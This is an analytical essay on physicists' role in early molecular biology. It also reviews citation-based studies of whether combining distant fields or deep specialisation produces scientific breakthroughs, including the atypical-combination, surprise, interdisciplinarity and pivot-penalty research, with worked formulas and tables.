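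Seymour Benzer did research on semiconductors before learning to work with phages at Cold Spring Harbor and in Delbrück's laboratory. He asked how fine a detail genetics could resolve, much as a physicist might ask of a microscope. By crossing enormous numbers of mutant phages and looking for very rare offspring, he located hundreds of separate mutation sites within two neighbouring genes. Until then, many geneticists had thought genes were indivisible.

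Walter Gilbert was a theoretical physicist at Harvard until Watson drew him into biology around 1960. He then isolated the lactose repressor with the biochemist Benno Müller-Hill, and later won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a method of sequencing DNA. Neither achievement seems to have drawn much on theoretical physics. Gilbert seems mostly to have brought ability and the confidence to start again, and he learned biochemistry in the lab.

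### What the physicists missed

Delbrück's original hope was not fulfilled. In *A Physicist Looks at Biology*, Delbrück (1949) still thought that atomic physics alone might be unable to explain how living things copy themselves, and that biologists might need new concepts. Four years later Watson and Crick showed that DNA consists of two strands whose bases fit together in specific pairs, so each strand can serve as a template for a new partner. This mechanism required only ordinary chemical bonds. Delbrück had been closer to the truth in 1937, before he became a biologist, when he called replication "a particular trick of organic chemistry" in a private memorandum that he later appended to his Nobel lecture.

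The first good evidence that genes consist of DNA came from medical bacteriology. Oswald Avery, who had studied pneumonia for decades at the Rockefeller Institute, knew that an extract from one type of pneumonia bacterium could permanently change another type. In 1944 he, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty reported that the active substance in the extract was DNA. Delbrück had known of this since 1943, when Avery's brother, who worked at the same university as Delbrück, showed him a letter about it. Yet the phage group made little of the discovery until 1952, when Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the DNA and protein of phages with different radioactive elements. They found that the DNA entered the bacterium while most of the protein stayed outside.

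Hayes considers the phage experiment less rigorous than Avery's and gives several reasons for the delay. Biologists knew of the effect in only one species, most thought DNA too monotonous to carry information, and traces of protein might have contaminated the extract. But he thinks the main reason was that it looked like a biochemistry problem. Delbrück had never studied chemistry as a student, and Luria later admitted that both of them had reacted against biochemistry, partly without realising it. This counts against the claim that outsiders notice what specialists overlook. The phage group shared the specialists' low opinion of DNA and was also prejudiced against biochemistry. Ignoring chemical detail had made its experiments simple, but it also kept the group from taking the best available clue seriously.

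Some of the physicists' influence may also have come from their standing. Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, argues that physics gave molecular biology authority as well as method. Jacob similarly wrote that a leading quantum physicist's interest in biology gave the field some legitimacy among young physicists. Biology had needed that legitimacy, since Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed all science other than physics as stamp-collecting, according to *Biophysics*.

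Physicists had funding as well as authority. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose director for natural sciences proposed the name "molecular biology" in 1938, offered Delbrück the fellowship that took him to California. It later paid half his salary at Vanderbilt University, where he taught physics, on condition that he could spend half his time on biology. If physicists did well partly because people listened to them and paid for their work, their success is weaker evidence that physics held the answers biology needed.

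Greslehner cites historians who call the story a founding myth that the scientists involved helped to write. He still finds the physicists' influence hard to dismiss. He quotes one account that says they asked simple questions of living things, designed experiments that gave simple answers, and convinced biologists that the secret of life was within reach. Gunther Stent, a member of the phage group, agreed that the group had failed to find new laws of physics, but thought its real achievement was a standard of experimental design and data analysis that settled disputes that had lasted ten years or more.

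The fluctuation test supports this defence well. Delbrück also gave phage research continuity it had lacked, since Burnet had moved to other work, another pioneer had died young, and Ellis went back to studying tumours. The defence is less convincing for the identification of DNA, where the phage group's methods did not make up for its lack of interest in chemistry.

### Counting the physicists who moved

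Even if all these discoveries had depended on physics, they wouldn't show that moving into biology gave a physicist good odds of success. The odds also depend on how many moved and achieved little. Suppose ten physicists made great discoveries after moving. If 100 had moved, one in ten succeeded, but if 2,000 had moved, only one in 200 did, and they might have done better to stay in physics. The ten famous careers would look the same in both cases. Counting the degrees of Nobel laureates doesn't solve this, since it also leaves out everyone who didn't win.

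Hayes reports that of about 130 people who took the first ten phage courses, at least 30, or 23%, became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is impressive for a summer course, but the students included biologists and biochemists, and becoming a recognised researcher is a much smaller achievement than making a breakthrough. Hayes also notes that up to 1953 about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from the biological sciences. Physicists would therefore have had to make well over half of the field's major discoveries to show any advantage over biologists. The 1969 Nobel Prize for phage research went to one physicist, Delbrück, and two non-physicists, Luria and Hershey, but three people are far too few to establish a rate.

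Delbrück's later career is one of the few failures on record. In the early 1950s he left phage research to study how living things sense their surroundings. He again looked for a simple organism and chose *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks grow towards light and away from nearby objects. He again gathered a group, this time mostly of physicists, and ran summer workshops that attracted more than 100 people. He continued this work until he died in 1981 but made no major breakthrough in the basic mechanism. Researchers using other organisms hadn't made one either.

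The fungus takes months to produce offspring from a cross, so genetic work on it was slow. Hayes reports a suggestion that the group should have put more effort into genetics and biochemistry early on, when it was producing many models with little experimental support. Delbrück took much the same approach to the fungus as to phage, so his training as a physicist cannot by itself explain why the phage work succeeded.

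## The statistical case that breakthroughs join distant knowledge

Studies of whole citation databases include ordinary papers as well as celebrated ones, so they give a better idea than famous careers do of how often crossing fields succeeds. Three such studies provide the best statistical support for the view that breakthroughs join distant knowledge. They measured the distance between pieces of knowledge in different ways, and all found that papers joining distant knowledge tend to attract more citations.

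### Unusual pairs in familiar company

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers from every field in Web of Science and recorded which journals appeared together in each reference list. Two large journals often appear together simply because researchers cite both so much, so the team could not rely on raw counts and had to estimate how often each pair would occur by chance.

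They did this by shuffling the citations. Suppose a chemistry paper from 1980 cites a chemistry article from 1975, and a history paper from 1980 cites a history article from 1975. The computer swaps the two references, so the chemistry paper now cites the history article and vice versa. It swaps two citations only if the citing papers are from the same year and the cited articles are too. After a huge number of swaps, every paper still has the same number of references and receives the same number of citations each year, but the subjects are thoroughly mixed. The shuffled network shows roughly what citations would look like if fields did not exist. According to the supplement to *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, the team made ten such networks, each with 302 million citations.

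Each pair of journals then gets a z-score for each year:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The observed count is how often the pair actually occurred, the expected count is its average over the ten shuffled networks, and the standard deviation measures how much the count varied among them. Suppose papers paired a botany journal with a metallurgy journal 40 times in one year, while the shuffled networks averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The z-score would be (40 − 100) / 15 = −4, so the pair would be atypical. If papers had paired the journals 130 times, the score would be +2, making the pair conventional.

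The supplement works through a 1980 paper about making compounds found in cannabis. Its 11 journal references form 55 pairs. *Tetrahedron*, a journal of organic chemistry, and *Experientia*, a general science journal, were paired 454 times in the reference lists of 1980, against 256 expected, and scored 21.55. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67. The shuffling matters because it accounts for how often each journal is cited. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* were paired 469 times, slightly more often than *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*, but both are cited so often that chance would have produced 3,147 pairings.

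Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper with two numbers. The median of its z-scores measures how conventional it is. The 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of its pairs fall below, captures its more unusual combinations. A paper whose 10th percentile is below zero has what might be called an atypical tail. Most science was very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. About 41% had an atypical tail.

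The table shows how papers from 1990 to 2000 fared. A hit is a paper in the top 5% of the whole database by citations over its first eight years, and "highly conventional" means the paper's median was in the upper half. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Reference list | Share of papers | Hits per 100 papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional, with an atypical tail | 6.7% | 9.11 | 12% |
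| Highly conventional, no atypical tail | 44% | 5.82 | 51% |
| Less conventional, with an atypical tail | 26% | 5.33 | 28% |
| Less conventional, no atypical tail | 23% | 2.05 | 9% |

Papers that added a few unusual pairs to a very familiar body of work became hits almost twice as often as the average paper. The chance of a hit was highest between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, whether or not a paper included unusual pairs and regardless of how many authors it had. This may be partly because readers find new ideas hard to absorb. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry rather than the calculus he had developed, and that Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of domestic animals.

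The last column is less favourable to the crossing view. Papers with unusual combinations were more likely to be hits, but about 60% of hits had no atypical tail, and half of all hits were conventional throughout.

A pair of journals can cross fields without being atypical. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of the pairs that joined two Web of Science fields were atypical. Web of Science puts *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* in different fields, but their z-score was 3,386 because geneticists routinely cite both. *The New England Journal of Medicine* paired with *Brain Research* scored −121. Many papers in the conventional half of the table must therefore have crossed fields by citing journals that are often cited together. The study supports the claim that rare combinations help, but it does not measure how much crossing fields helps in general.

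Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to write papers with an atypical tail. Among papers with three or more authors, 49.7% had one, compared with 36.1% of papers by one author. Team papers were otherwise just as conventional, and they were more often hits at almost every mix of conventional and unusual pairs. But a team, such as a chemist and a pharmacologist, can produce an unusual reference list while each member does only what they were trained to do.

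The basic result has held up well when others have repeated the method. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) applied it to almost 38 million papers in a different database, Microsoft Academic Graph. Highly conventional papers with an atypical tail were again the rarest kind and the most successful. Their hit rate for the 1990s was 7.85 per 100, lower than the original 9.11 but still well above 5.

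### Combinations that a model did not expect

Random shuffling is a crude standard because chemists are more likely to cite other chemists than to cite historians. Shi and Evans instead modeled what researchers were likely to combine next, and defined a paper's surprise as how improbable its combination was under that model. They scored combinations of contents (keywords for a paper's subject matter, such as diseases, chemicals and methods) and combinations of contexts (the journals it cites).

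The model gives each keyword a position in a space of research topics and a number for its prominence. A position consists of probabilities of belonging to each of several regions of the space, which add up to 1. The expected number of papers that use a particular combination is

λ = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × Π_i r_i

where θ_id is the probability that keyword *i* belongs to region *d*, and r_i is the keyword's prominence. For each region, the model multiplies together the probabilities for all the keywords in the combination. It then adds up the regions and multiplies the sum by the keywords' prominence. Journals work in the same way.

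Suppose there are only two regions, one for immunology and one for optics. "Antibody" has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, "vaccine" has 0.8 and 0.2, and "laser" has 0.1 and 0.9. Pairing "antibody" with "vaccine" gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Pairing "antibody" with "laser" gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If all three words are equally prominent, the model predicts about four times as many papers combining "antibody" with "vaccine", so a paper combining "antibody" with "laser" is more surprising.

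Shi and Evans fitted the model to three collections: 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers from the journals of the American Physical Society, and 6.5 million US patents. They trained it on earlier years and tested it on the next. Given a real combination of keywords and a random one, the model assigned the real one a higher probability at least 95% of the time in all three collections. With combinations of journals, or of technology classes for patents, it did so 83% to 99% of the time. Most research evidently combines things in quite predictable ways, which makes the exceptions easier to identify.

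Among biomedical papers, those with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits (the top 10% of their year by citations), and those with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely. Papers that were extremely surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. The two kinds of surprise were almost uncorrelated, and a paper could have one without the other. For example, one of the 15 most cited papers of all time describes a program for searching databases of protein and DNA sequences. It ranked in the 97th percentile for context, because it drew on both computing and biology, but only in the 15th for content, because it reported no surprising biological discovery.

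Context is closer than content to what people usually mean by crossing fields, so its stronger link with hits favours the crossing view. However, papers behind Nobel Prizes tended to have unusual contents and rather ordinary contexts. Shi and Evans also compared their scores with labels given by biomedical scientists who recommend papers on a review website. Papers with surprising contents were especially likely to carry labels such as "new finding", and those with surprising contexts labels such as "technical advance", "interesting hypothesis" and "controversial". These labels are useful support because they came from expert readers and not from citation counts.

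The result most relevant to what scientists themselves do is the one for expeditions, in which researchers publish for the audience of a distant field. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits, and the chance was higher even when neither the team nor its members had varied backgrounds. The link was even stronger in physics. Researchers on an expedition can keep using what they know, whereas those who pivot move away from the knowledge their earlier work drew on. This may be why expeditions look so successful when pivots tend to lower a paper's impact.

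The results for patents were different. The most surprising patents were about twice as likely to be hits, but expeditions had no significant effect. Shi and Evans attribute this to weaker boundaries between fields. Inventors cite distant technologies about as readily as close ones, while scientists cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in far more than distant ones. Patent examiners also do not enforce disciplinary boundaries.

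If reviewers do resist work from outsiders, the figure of 3.5 could be misleading, because it covers only published papers. Suppose outsiders and insiders each submit 1,000 papers to a field's journals. The journals accept only the best 100 from outsiders, of which 35 become hits, and 400 from insiders, of which 40 become hits. A published paper by outsiders is then 3.5 times as likely to be a hit (35% compared with 10%), but a submitted paper by outsiders is slightly less likely to become one (3.5% compared with 4%). Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could not study rejected papers, and they expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on how much scepticism new work has to survive. They also call for experiments to test whether expeditions cause advances, which their data cannot show.

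### Distance on a map of science

In *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, Larivière, Haustein and Börner measured how far apart a paper's cited subjects were on a map of 554 subdisciplines. The map places subdisciplines closer together when their journals have more similar references and keywords. The researchers studied 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012 that each cited at least two subdisciplines. For every pair of subdisciplines that at least 30 papers cited together, they calculated those papers' scientific impact.

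Each pair received two scores. For example, a paper on epidemics might cite both history and medicine and receive 12 citations. If papers that cite history average 4 citations and papers that cite medicine average 20, the paper scores 12 / 4 = 3 against history and 12 / 20 = 0.6 against medicine. In the study, a pair is "win-win" if its papers beat both averages. This was true of 69.9% of pairs, while only 3.3% fell short of both.

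The authors then sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance. The table shows half of them.

| Distance between the subdisciplines | Mean relative citations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest tenth of pairs | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Third tenth | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Fifth tenth | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Seventh tenth | 1.64 | 1.48 |
| Farthest tenth | 1.72 | 1.50 |

The mean rises with distance across all the groups, but the median barely changes after the seventh. Larivière and colleagues conclude that a few pairs with very high citation rates account for most of the rise over the longest distances. The most extreme of these pairs combined research on chest surgery with research on air quality and scored 27.22. A typical pair still did better at a moderate distance than at a short one, but hardly any better at a very long distance than at a long one.

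The method also gives more weight to papers that cite more subdisciplines. A paper that cites *n* subdisciplines counts *n*² − *n* times, which is twice for two subdisciplines and 90 times for ten. This helps explain how the average pair could score 1.54 when an average paper should score about 1. Papers with many references also tend to attract more citations, whatever their subject, and the study doesn't adjust for the number of references.

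A simpler comparison in the same study counts each paper once. Papers citing a single subdiscipline received 0.66 times the average number of citations for their own subdiscipline and year, and papers citing five or more exceeded the average. But the map covered only 32.1% of all references, because many cited works were too old or not in the database. Some of the papers that seemed to cite one subdiscipline may just have had few references on the map.

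### When citation habits differ

Earlier studies had conflicting results. Larivière and colleagues cite an analysis of 37,000 papers from two British universities in which interdisciplinary papers did no better than average. In another study, biomedical papers received fewer citations the more they cited other disciplines. In every discipline, papers that were very interdisciplinary or hardly interdisciplinary did worse than those in between.

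Differences in citation habits could produce some of this disagreement. Medical researchers write many papers with long reference lists, so a historian who cites medicine and attracts medical readers will probably collect more citations than other historians. A medical researcher who cites history may well collect fewer than other medical researchers. Neither result would be strong evidence of the quality of the ideas.

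Using two scores for each pair solves only part of the problem. The epidemics paper's 12 citations are exactly halfway between the averages of 4 and 20, but its two scores average (3 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.8, which makes a paper in the middle look like a large success. This effect grows as the difference between two subdisciplines' citation habits increases. If distant subdisciplines also tend to differ more in these habits, some of the rise from 1.26 to 1.72 would appear even if combining them brought no benefit.

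The share of win-win pairs is less vulnerable, because a paper must beat both averages. It was 62.4% in the nearest group, around 71% in most of the middle groups, and 73.0% in the farthest. This supports a real advantage for combining fields beyond the nearest ones, but shows little further gain from greater distance. The advantage also varied by discipline. Distant pairs averaged about twice the relative citations of close pairs in the humanities and 1.42 times in the social sciences, but about the same in brain research and the medical specialties.

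### Whether unusual references indicate new ideas

Even a perfectly fair citation count would leave open whether these studies measure novelty. Fontana and colleagues, whose physics articles showed that atypicality overlaps with interdisciplinarity, compared the atypicality score with established measures of how diverse a reference list is. Three of them separate different aspects of diversity:

- Variety is the number of fields cited, *v*.
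- Balance is how evenly the references are spread among those fields: b = −(1 / log v) × Σ f_i log f_i, where f_i is the share of references that go to field *i*.
- Disparity is the average distance between the fields: d = (1 / (v(v − 1))) × Σ (1 − p_ij), adding up over all ordered pairs of different fields. Here p_ij is the proximity of fields *i* and *j*, from 0 to 1, based on how similar their patterns of co-citation are.

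Suppose a paper has eight references to optics and two to nuclear physics, and the proximity of the two fields is 0.1. Its variety is 2, its balance is about 0.72 (an even split would score 1), and its disparity is 0.9. If the two nuclear physics references were instead to a field with a proximity to optics of 0.7, the disparity would fall to 0.3, while the variety and balance would stay the same. A fourth measure, the integration score, combines all three by summing (1 − p_ij) × f_i × f_j. With the original proximity of 0.1, the paper scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.288.

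The atypicality score correlated at 0.912 with disparity and 0.887 with the integration score. The correlations were just as strong after Fontana and colleagues shuffled the references at random, so the overlap comes from the formulas. The two kinds of measure also had much the same relationship with citation impact. Impact rose with disparity up to a point and then fell, even though all the articles were in physics.

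They also checked 61 landmark articles, which had contributed to a Nobel Prize or appeared on the American Physical Society's lists of milestones. Their average atypicality was 0.62, the same as for all the articles. Sixteen were in the top fifth, compared with about 12 expected by chance, and none were in the top 1%. The papers on giant magnetoresistance and on cooling atoms with lasers were among those that did not stand out by this score.

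Defenders of the crossing view can answer the first objection fairly well. If atypicality mostly measures interdisciplinarity, the study by Uzzi and colleagues should not be called evidence about novelty, but it is still evidence about joining distant knowledge, which is what the crossing view is about. The landmark articles are a bigger problem for the view. They showed no clear tendency to join distant branches of physics, and they are much closer to what people mean by breakthroughs than the top 5% of papers by citations.

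That test, however, covered only citations among the Society's own journals, so it could not detect what a landmark paper borrowed from chemistry or biology. The results suggest that physicists can make major discoveries without combining distant parts of physics, but they do not rule out gains from other sciences.

### Shuffling references within one field

The choice of random baseline also affects the results. Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Co-citations in context*, point out that about 80% of the references in physical science papers are to other physical science papers. The equivalent figure for the life sciences is about 90%. Shuffling references across the whole database ignores this. Their collection of applied physics papers contained one reference to genetics before such a shuffle and 1,496 after it.

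They therefore shuffled references separately within collections of papers on applied physics, immunology and metabolism. In immunology, this alone switched 28.6% of the journal pairs between conventional and atypical. They found the same pattern as Uzzi and colleagues across the whole database, but it did not hold within the three collections. In immunology and metabolism, conventional references were associated with more hits, while atypical references had no consistent link to hits. In applied physics, atypical references mattered more than conventional ones.

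The best mixture even changed from year to year. When a hit meant a paper in the top 10%, applied physics papers from 1995 did best if they were atypical but not highly conventional, with 12.3% becoming hits, compared with 10.9% of those that were both. In 1985 and 2005, papers that were both did better than those that were only atypical.

The two baselines test somewhat different things. A shuffle across all of science compares real papers with what we would expect if there were no fields, so it is suitable for testing whether papers that bridge distant subjects do well. A shuffle within immunology measures whether a combination is unusual for immunologists. That measure did not predict hits in immunology, which does not rule out an advantage for bridging distant subjects but does count against a general rule that the best papers in every field add something unusual to a conventional base.

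Uzzi and colleagues described their pattern as nearly universal. In their supplement, the favoured mixture had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of 243 subfields and came first or second in 86.3%, which is a strong tendency with many exceptions. An earlier critique, which Bradley and colleagues summarise, found that three multidisciplinary journals accounted for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. A journal that publishes every subject can make a pair look unusual even when the two cited articles are closely related, as when a chemist cites a chemistry article that appeared in such a journal.

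### Slow recognition

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) raised a different problem in *Bias Against Novelty in Science*, which could mean that the other studies understate the value of crossing fields. They searched 661,643 papers published in 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A paper's novelty score was the sum of 1 − p_ij over its new pairs, where p_ij measures how close the two journals are, so more distant pairs added more. About 88% of papers had no new pairs and scored zero.

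As Fontana and colleagues describe the results, novel papers were more likely to be among the most highly cited and to gain recognition in other fields. But their citations took longer to arrive and varied more from paper to paper, and the papers tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors, whose recent articles receive fewer citations on average. According to Ke and colleagues, novel papers had no significant advantage over a short period. A study that counts citations for only a few years may therefore miss some of the papers that best support the crossing view. It would also make crossing look like a poor choice to a young researcher who needs a job within three years.

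Fontana and colleagues also question this measure. Once one paper has cited *Science* together with *Research Policy*, no later pairing of those journals counts as new, whatever the articles are about. In their physics data, which used subject codes instead of journals, randomly shuffling the references did not change the link between the score and later citations. This suggests that the score reflected features of the citation network, such as how many citations papers make and receive, rather than what each paper had combined. Of the 61 landmark articles, 44 scored zero.

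The delay also appears with another measure. In *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) used the atypicality score alongside a measure of disruption. A paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced its predecessors. Atypical papers were nearly twice as likely as conventional ones to be disruptive, but the process took ten years or longer, so the eight-year window that Uzzi and colleagues used could miss part of it. Disruption scores also come from citations, so they do not independently test whether the papers contained better ideas.

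### The link in recent studies

Researchers still have not agreed on how to measure novelty. Zhao and Zhang's *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) finds that peer review is the only generally recognised way to judge it across disciplines. Work from the past two years shows a weaker or less regular link between novelty and impact than the three original studies did.

Ke and colleagues found that the advantage of adding unusual pairs to a conventional base has shrunk. Papers that did this had a hit rate of 9.08 per 100 in the 1960s and 7.37 in the 2000s, compared with an overall rate of 5 in both decades. The later rate is still almost 50% above the overall rate. Ke and colleagues suggest that ties to a field's canon may now matter more for reaching the top. If so, the change would reflect how researchers cite papers, and distant knowledge could be as useful as ever.

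Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Novelty Measurement Indicator of Academic Papers*, got a more negative result. They considered a paper novel if the works it cites rarely cite each other. Their score is

KE = 1 − ∛(2L / (N(N − 1)))

where *N* is the number of references and *L* is the number of citation links among them. Ten references can form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs are linked, the score is 1 − ∛0.2, or about 0.42. With no links at all, it is 1.

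Liang and colleagues compared the novelty of about 20,000 papers from three groups, published in five years between 2005 and 2025. Uncited papers were the most novel on average, followed by the top 1% by citations, and then papers in *Science* and *Nature*. Only 35.2% of the *Science* and *Nature* papers scored above the overall average, compared with 56.8% of the uncited ones. A small positive link between citations and novelty disappeared once they accounted for the number of references.

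The comparison is not quite fair to novel work. Social science papers score higher on this measure, and they made up about 43% of the uncited group but only 4% of the *Science* and *Nature* group. Papers from 2025 had also had hardly any time to collect citations. The loss of the link after adjusting for references is harder to dismiss, although Uzzi and colleagues report in their supplement that their pattern survived a similar adjustment. The two scores may measure different things, since references that do not cite each other can come from distant fields or from neglected areas of the same field.

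*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) uses a language model instead of reference lists to judge whether a paper is new in its theory, methods or results. Of 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications*, almost all were new either only in their results or in all three respects. Those with only new results received significantly more citations and were more likely to reach the top 1% and the top 10%. The model makes some mistakes, and the same journal selected all the articles, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The labels also don't record where an idea came from. If an archaeologist used radiocarbon dating to overturn a chronology, the labels would show new results and an old method, but not that the method came from chemistry.

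## The case that depth of expertise matters more

Studies of reference lists start from finished papers, whose authors had already learned what they needed to write them. These studies leave out the years spent learning and the promising ideas that failed because someone had learned too little. People who hold the depth view think both the learning time and the number of failed ideas are large and growing.

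### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2009) made the argument precise with a model of how inventors train. Future inventors choose how broad an area to master. A broader area gives them more to work with, but it takes longer to learn and leaves fewer years for inventing.

Suppose reaching the frontier of one topic takes two years, so someone who studies for eight years can master four topics. A generation later there is more to know, and each topic takes three years. Mastering four topics would then take 12 years. A student could instead stop after eight years with fewer than three topics, or compromise on three topics in nine years, which makes education a little longer and expertise a little narrower. A problem that requires all four topics, which one person could once have solved, now needs a team.

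Jones checked these predictions against a large set of records on individual inventors. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. They were also more specialised and more likely to work in teams in areas with more to learn, but their age at first invention hardly varied between areas. In his model, this is because people choose what they study. Few would enter an area that demanded many more years of training for the same reward, so inventors in areas with more to learn narrow their expertise instead. The average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their major contributions also rose, by about six years over the twentieth century.

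The LessWrong forum post *against the burden of knowledge* argues that new knowledge often replaces old. Chemists no longer have to learn alchemy, and symbolic equations spared mathematicians much of the wordy geometry that the Greeks used for algebra. A reader also asks whether ageing populations could explain the rising ages. Both points weaken the evidence on age, but neither explains why inventors became more specialised. They would not have needed to specialise more if old knowledge had become unnecessary as fast as new knowledge accumulated.

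The burden of knowledge makes it harder for each researcher to cross into another field, because a second field takes longer to learn than it used to. But it also makes narrow experts depend on one another, so papers that combine distant knowledge could become more common even while individual researchers cross fields less.

### How far a researcher moves

Jones was also part of the team behind the largest study of what happens when researchers leave familiar ground. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, gave each paper a pivot score, which compares the journals it cites with those its author cited over the previous three years. If **p** lists how often the author cited each journal in those years, and **n** lists how often the new paper cites each one, then

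pivot = 1 − (**p** · **n**) / (|**p**| × |**n**|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which depends on the proportions of the references, not their number.

| Journal | Citations in the past three years | Citations in the new paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 40 | 3 |
| Physics | 30 | 0 |
| Archaeology | 0 | 4 |

The numerator is 40 × 3 + 30 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 120. The two lengths are √(40² + 30²) = 50 and √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the similarity is 120 / (50 × 5) = 0.48 and the pivot is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The pivot would have been 1 if the new paper had cited only archaeology, and 0 if it had cited chemistry and physics in the old proportions. A paper with several authors gets the average of their scores.

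The study's supplement gives three examples from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. A virologist who had studied a related coronavirus in camels published a paper on isolating the new one and scored 0.18. A researcher who had worked on immune responses to HIV and influenza wrote about a COVID-19 vaccine and scored 0.51. A third, who had written about the statistics of urban crime, co-wrote a paper on forecasting the epidemic and scored 0.95.

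Most pivots are smaller than a change of field. Hill and colleagues sorted science into 22 broad fields and found that papers by authors who stayed in their field had an average pivot of about 0.5, compared with about 0.7 for papers by authors who entered a new one. Much of what follows is therefore about the value of knowing one's own specialty within a field.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues studied 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. The hit rate was 7.4% among papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% among those with the largest.

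The gap was wider among the most cited papers. Of every 1,000 papers in the top 0.1% by citations, about 191 came from the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots and about 27 from the tenth with the largest, where an even spread would give 100 each. Large pivots did worse on average and were also rarer at the very top, which counts against the view that they usually fail but occasionally succeed enormously.

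The result doesn't depend on a particular cut-off. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. The penalty was also similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years. Papers with new journal pairings tend to gain recognition slowly, but if that fully explained the penalty, it should have shrunk noticeably by the tenth year.

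In 93.5% of 153 fields, larger pivots were linked to fewer hits. The ten exceptions contained only 0.18% of the papers, and the pivot measure may work badly in some of them. In computing, for instance, databases often treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so researchers who attend the same conference every year can seem to be pivoting.

Hill and colleagues also found a penalty for inventors. They measured pivots in 1.72 million US patents using the technology classes of the earlier patents each one cited, instead of journals. Patents with larger pivots were less likely to be highly cited, whether the analysis used 9 broad classes or more than 210,000 narrow ones. They were also worth less to the companies that owned them, judging by how share prices moved on the day the patent was issued. Share prices don't depend on scientists' citation habits, so this is useful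 independent evidence of the penalty.

### The same person at different distances

People who pivot a lot may differ from people who don't. A weak researcher, for example, might keep changing topics because nothing works out, so low impact would cause the pivoting rather than result from it. Hill and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same person. The table shows their estimates for about 3.7 million author-paper pairs from 2005 to 2010. Each figure is how much the chance of a hit falls between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1, assuming a straight-line relationship.

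| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| Papers by anyone | 7.5 percentage points |
| Papers by the same person | 4.1 points |
| Papers by the same person, in journals of the same field | 4.3 points |
| Papers by the same person, in the same journal | 3.1 points |

In this sample, about 45% of the raw penalty reflected differences between people. The rest remained when each researcher was compared only with themselves, and 4.1 points is a lot when the average hit rate is 5%.

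The last row helps to show whether pivots fail because the author is new to the subject or because readers in another field have never heard of the author. If unfamiliar readers were the only cause, the penalty should have vanished among papers by the same person in the same journal, but it weakened by 26%. Even that may overstate the audience's role, because a journal's editors apply roughly the same standard to everything they accept, so comparing papers within a journal hides some of the difference in quality between them.

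Other research on individual careers also supports specialising, at least in the early years. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared the same researchers at different times and found that an increase of one standard deviation in specialisation was associated with about 25% more citations per paper. The benefit shrank as careers went on, but specialising never became a disadvantage. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng and colleagues (2019) found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than others during their first 12 years or so, and more than others after that. They suggest that young scientists may switch because a topic is too hard or doesn't interest them. Established scientists have more to bring to a new topic, and a failure would probably do them less harm.

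Hill and colleagues found the penalty at every career stage, but their evidence on how it changes over a career is mixed. Across all authors in 2010, it grew very slightly with experience. When they compared papers by the same person, and included only authors with exactly five publications in the previous three years, the penalty was largest one to three years into a career (5.0 points) and smallest after ten years (3.1 points).

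### Retractions and the pandemic

Comparing scientists with themselves still doesn't show whether changing direction makes their papers worse, because they may change direction after running out of ideas or losing a grant, when their next papers might have been poor anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events outside a researcher's control that would push them towards new work, and chose retractions.

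The team started with 13,455 retracted papers. A retraction gives anyone building on the paper a reason to move to other research. The team excluded the people who wrote the retracted papers, since their reputations might suffer directly, and followed researchers who had cited the papers before they were retracted. It compared them with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year, matched by how much they had published. If both groups were on similar paths before the retraction, a difference that appears afterwards is probably due to it.

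Among 18,505 researchers who had cited a retracted paper at least twice, the average pivot rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Among the larger group who had cited one at least once, the average pivot rose by 0.025 and the hit rate fell by 0.4 points. As one would expect, people who relied more heavily on the retracted work moved further.

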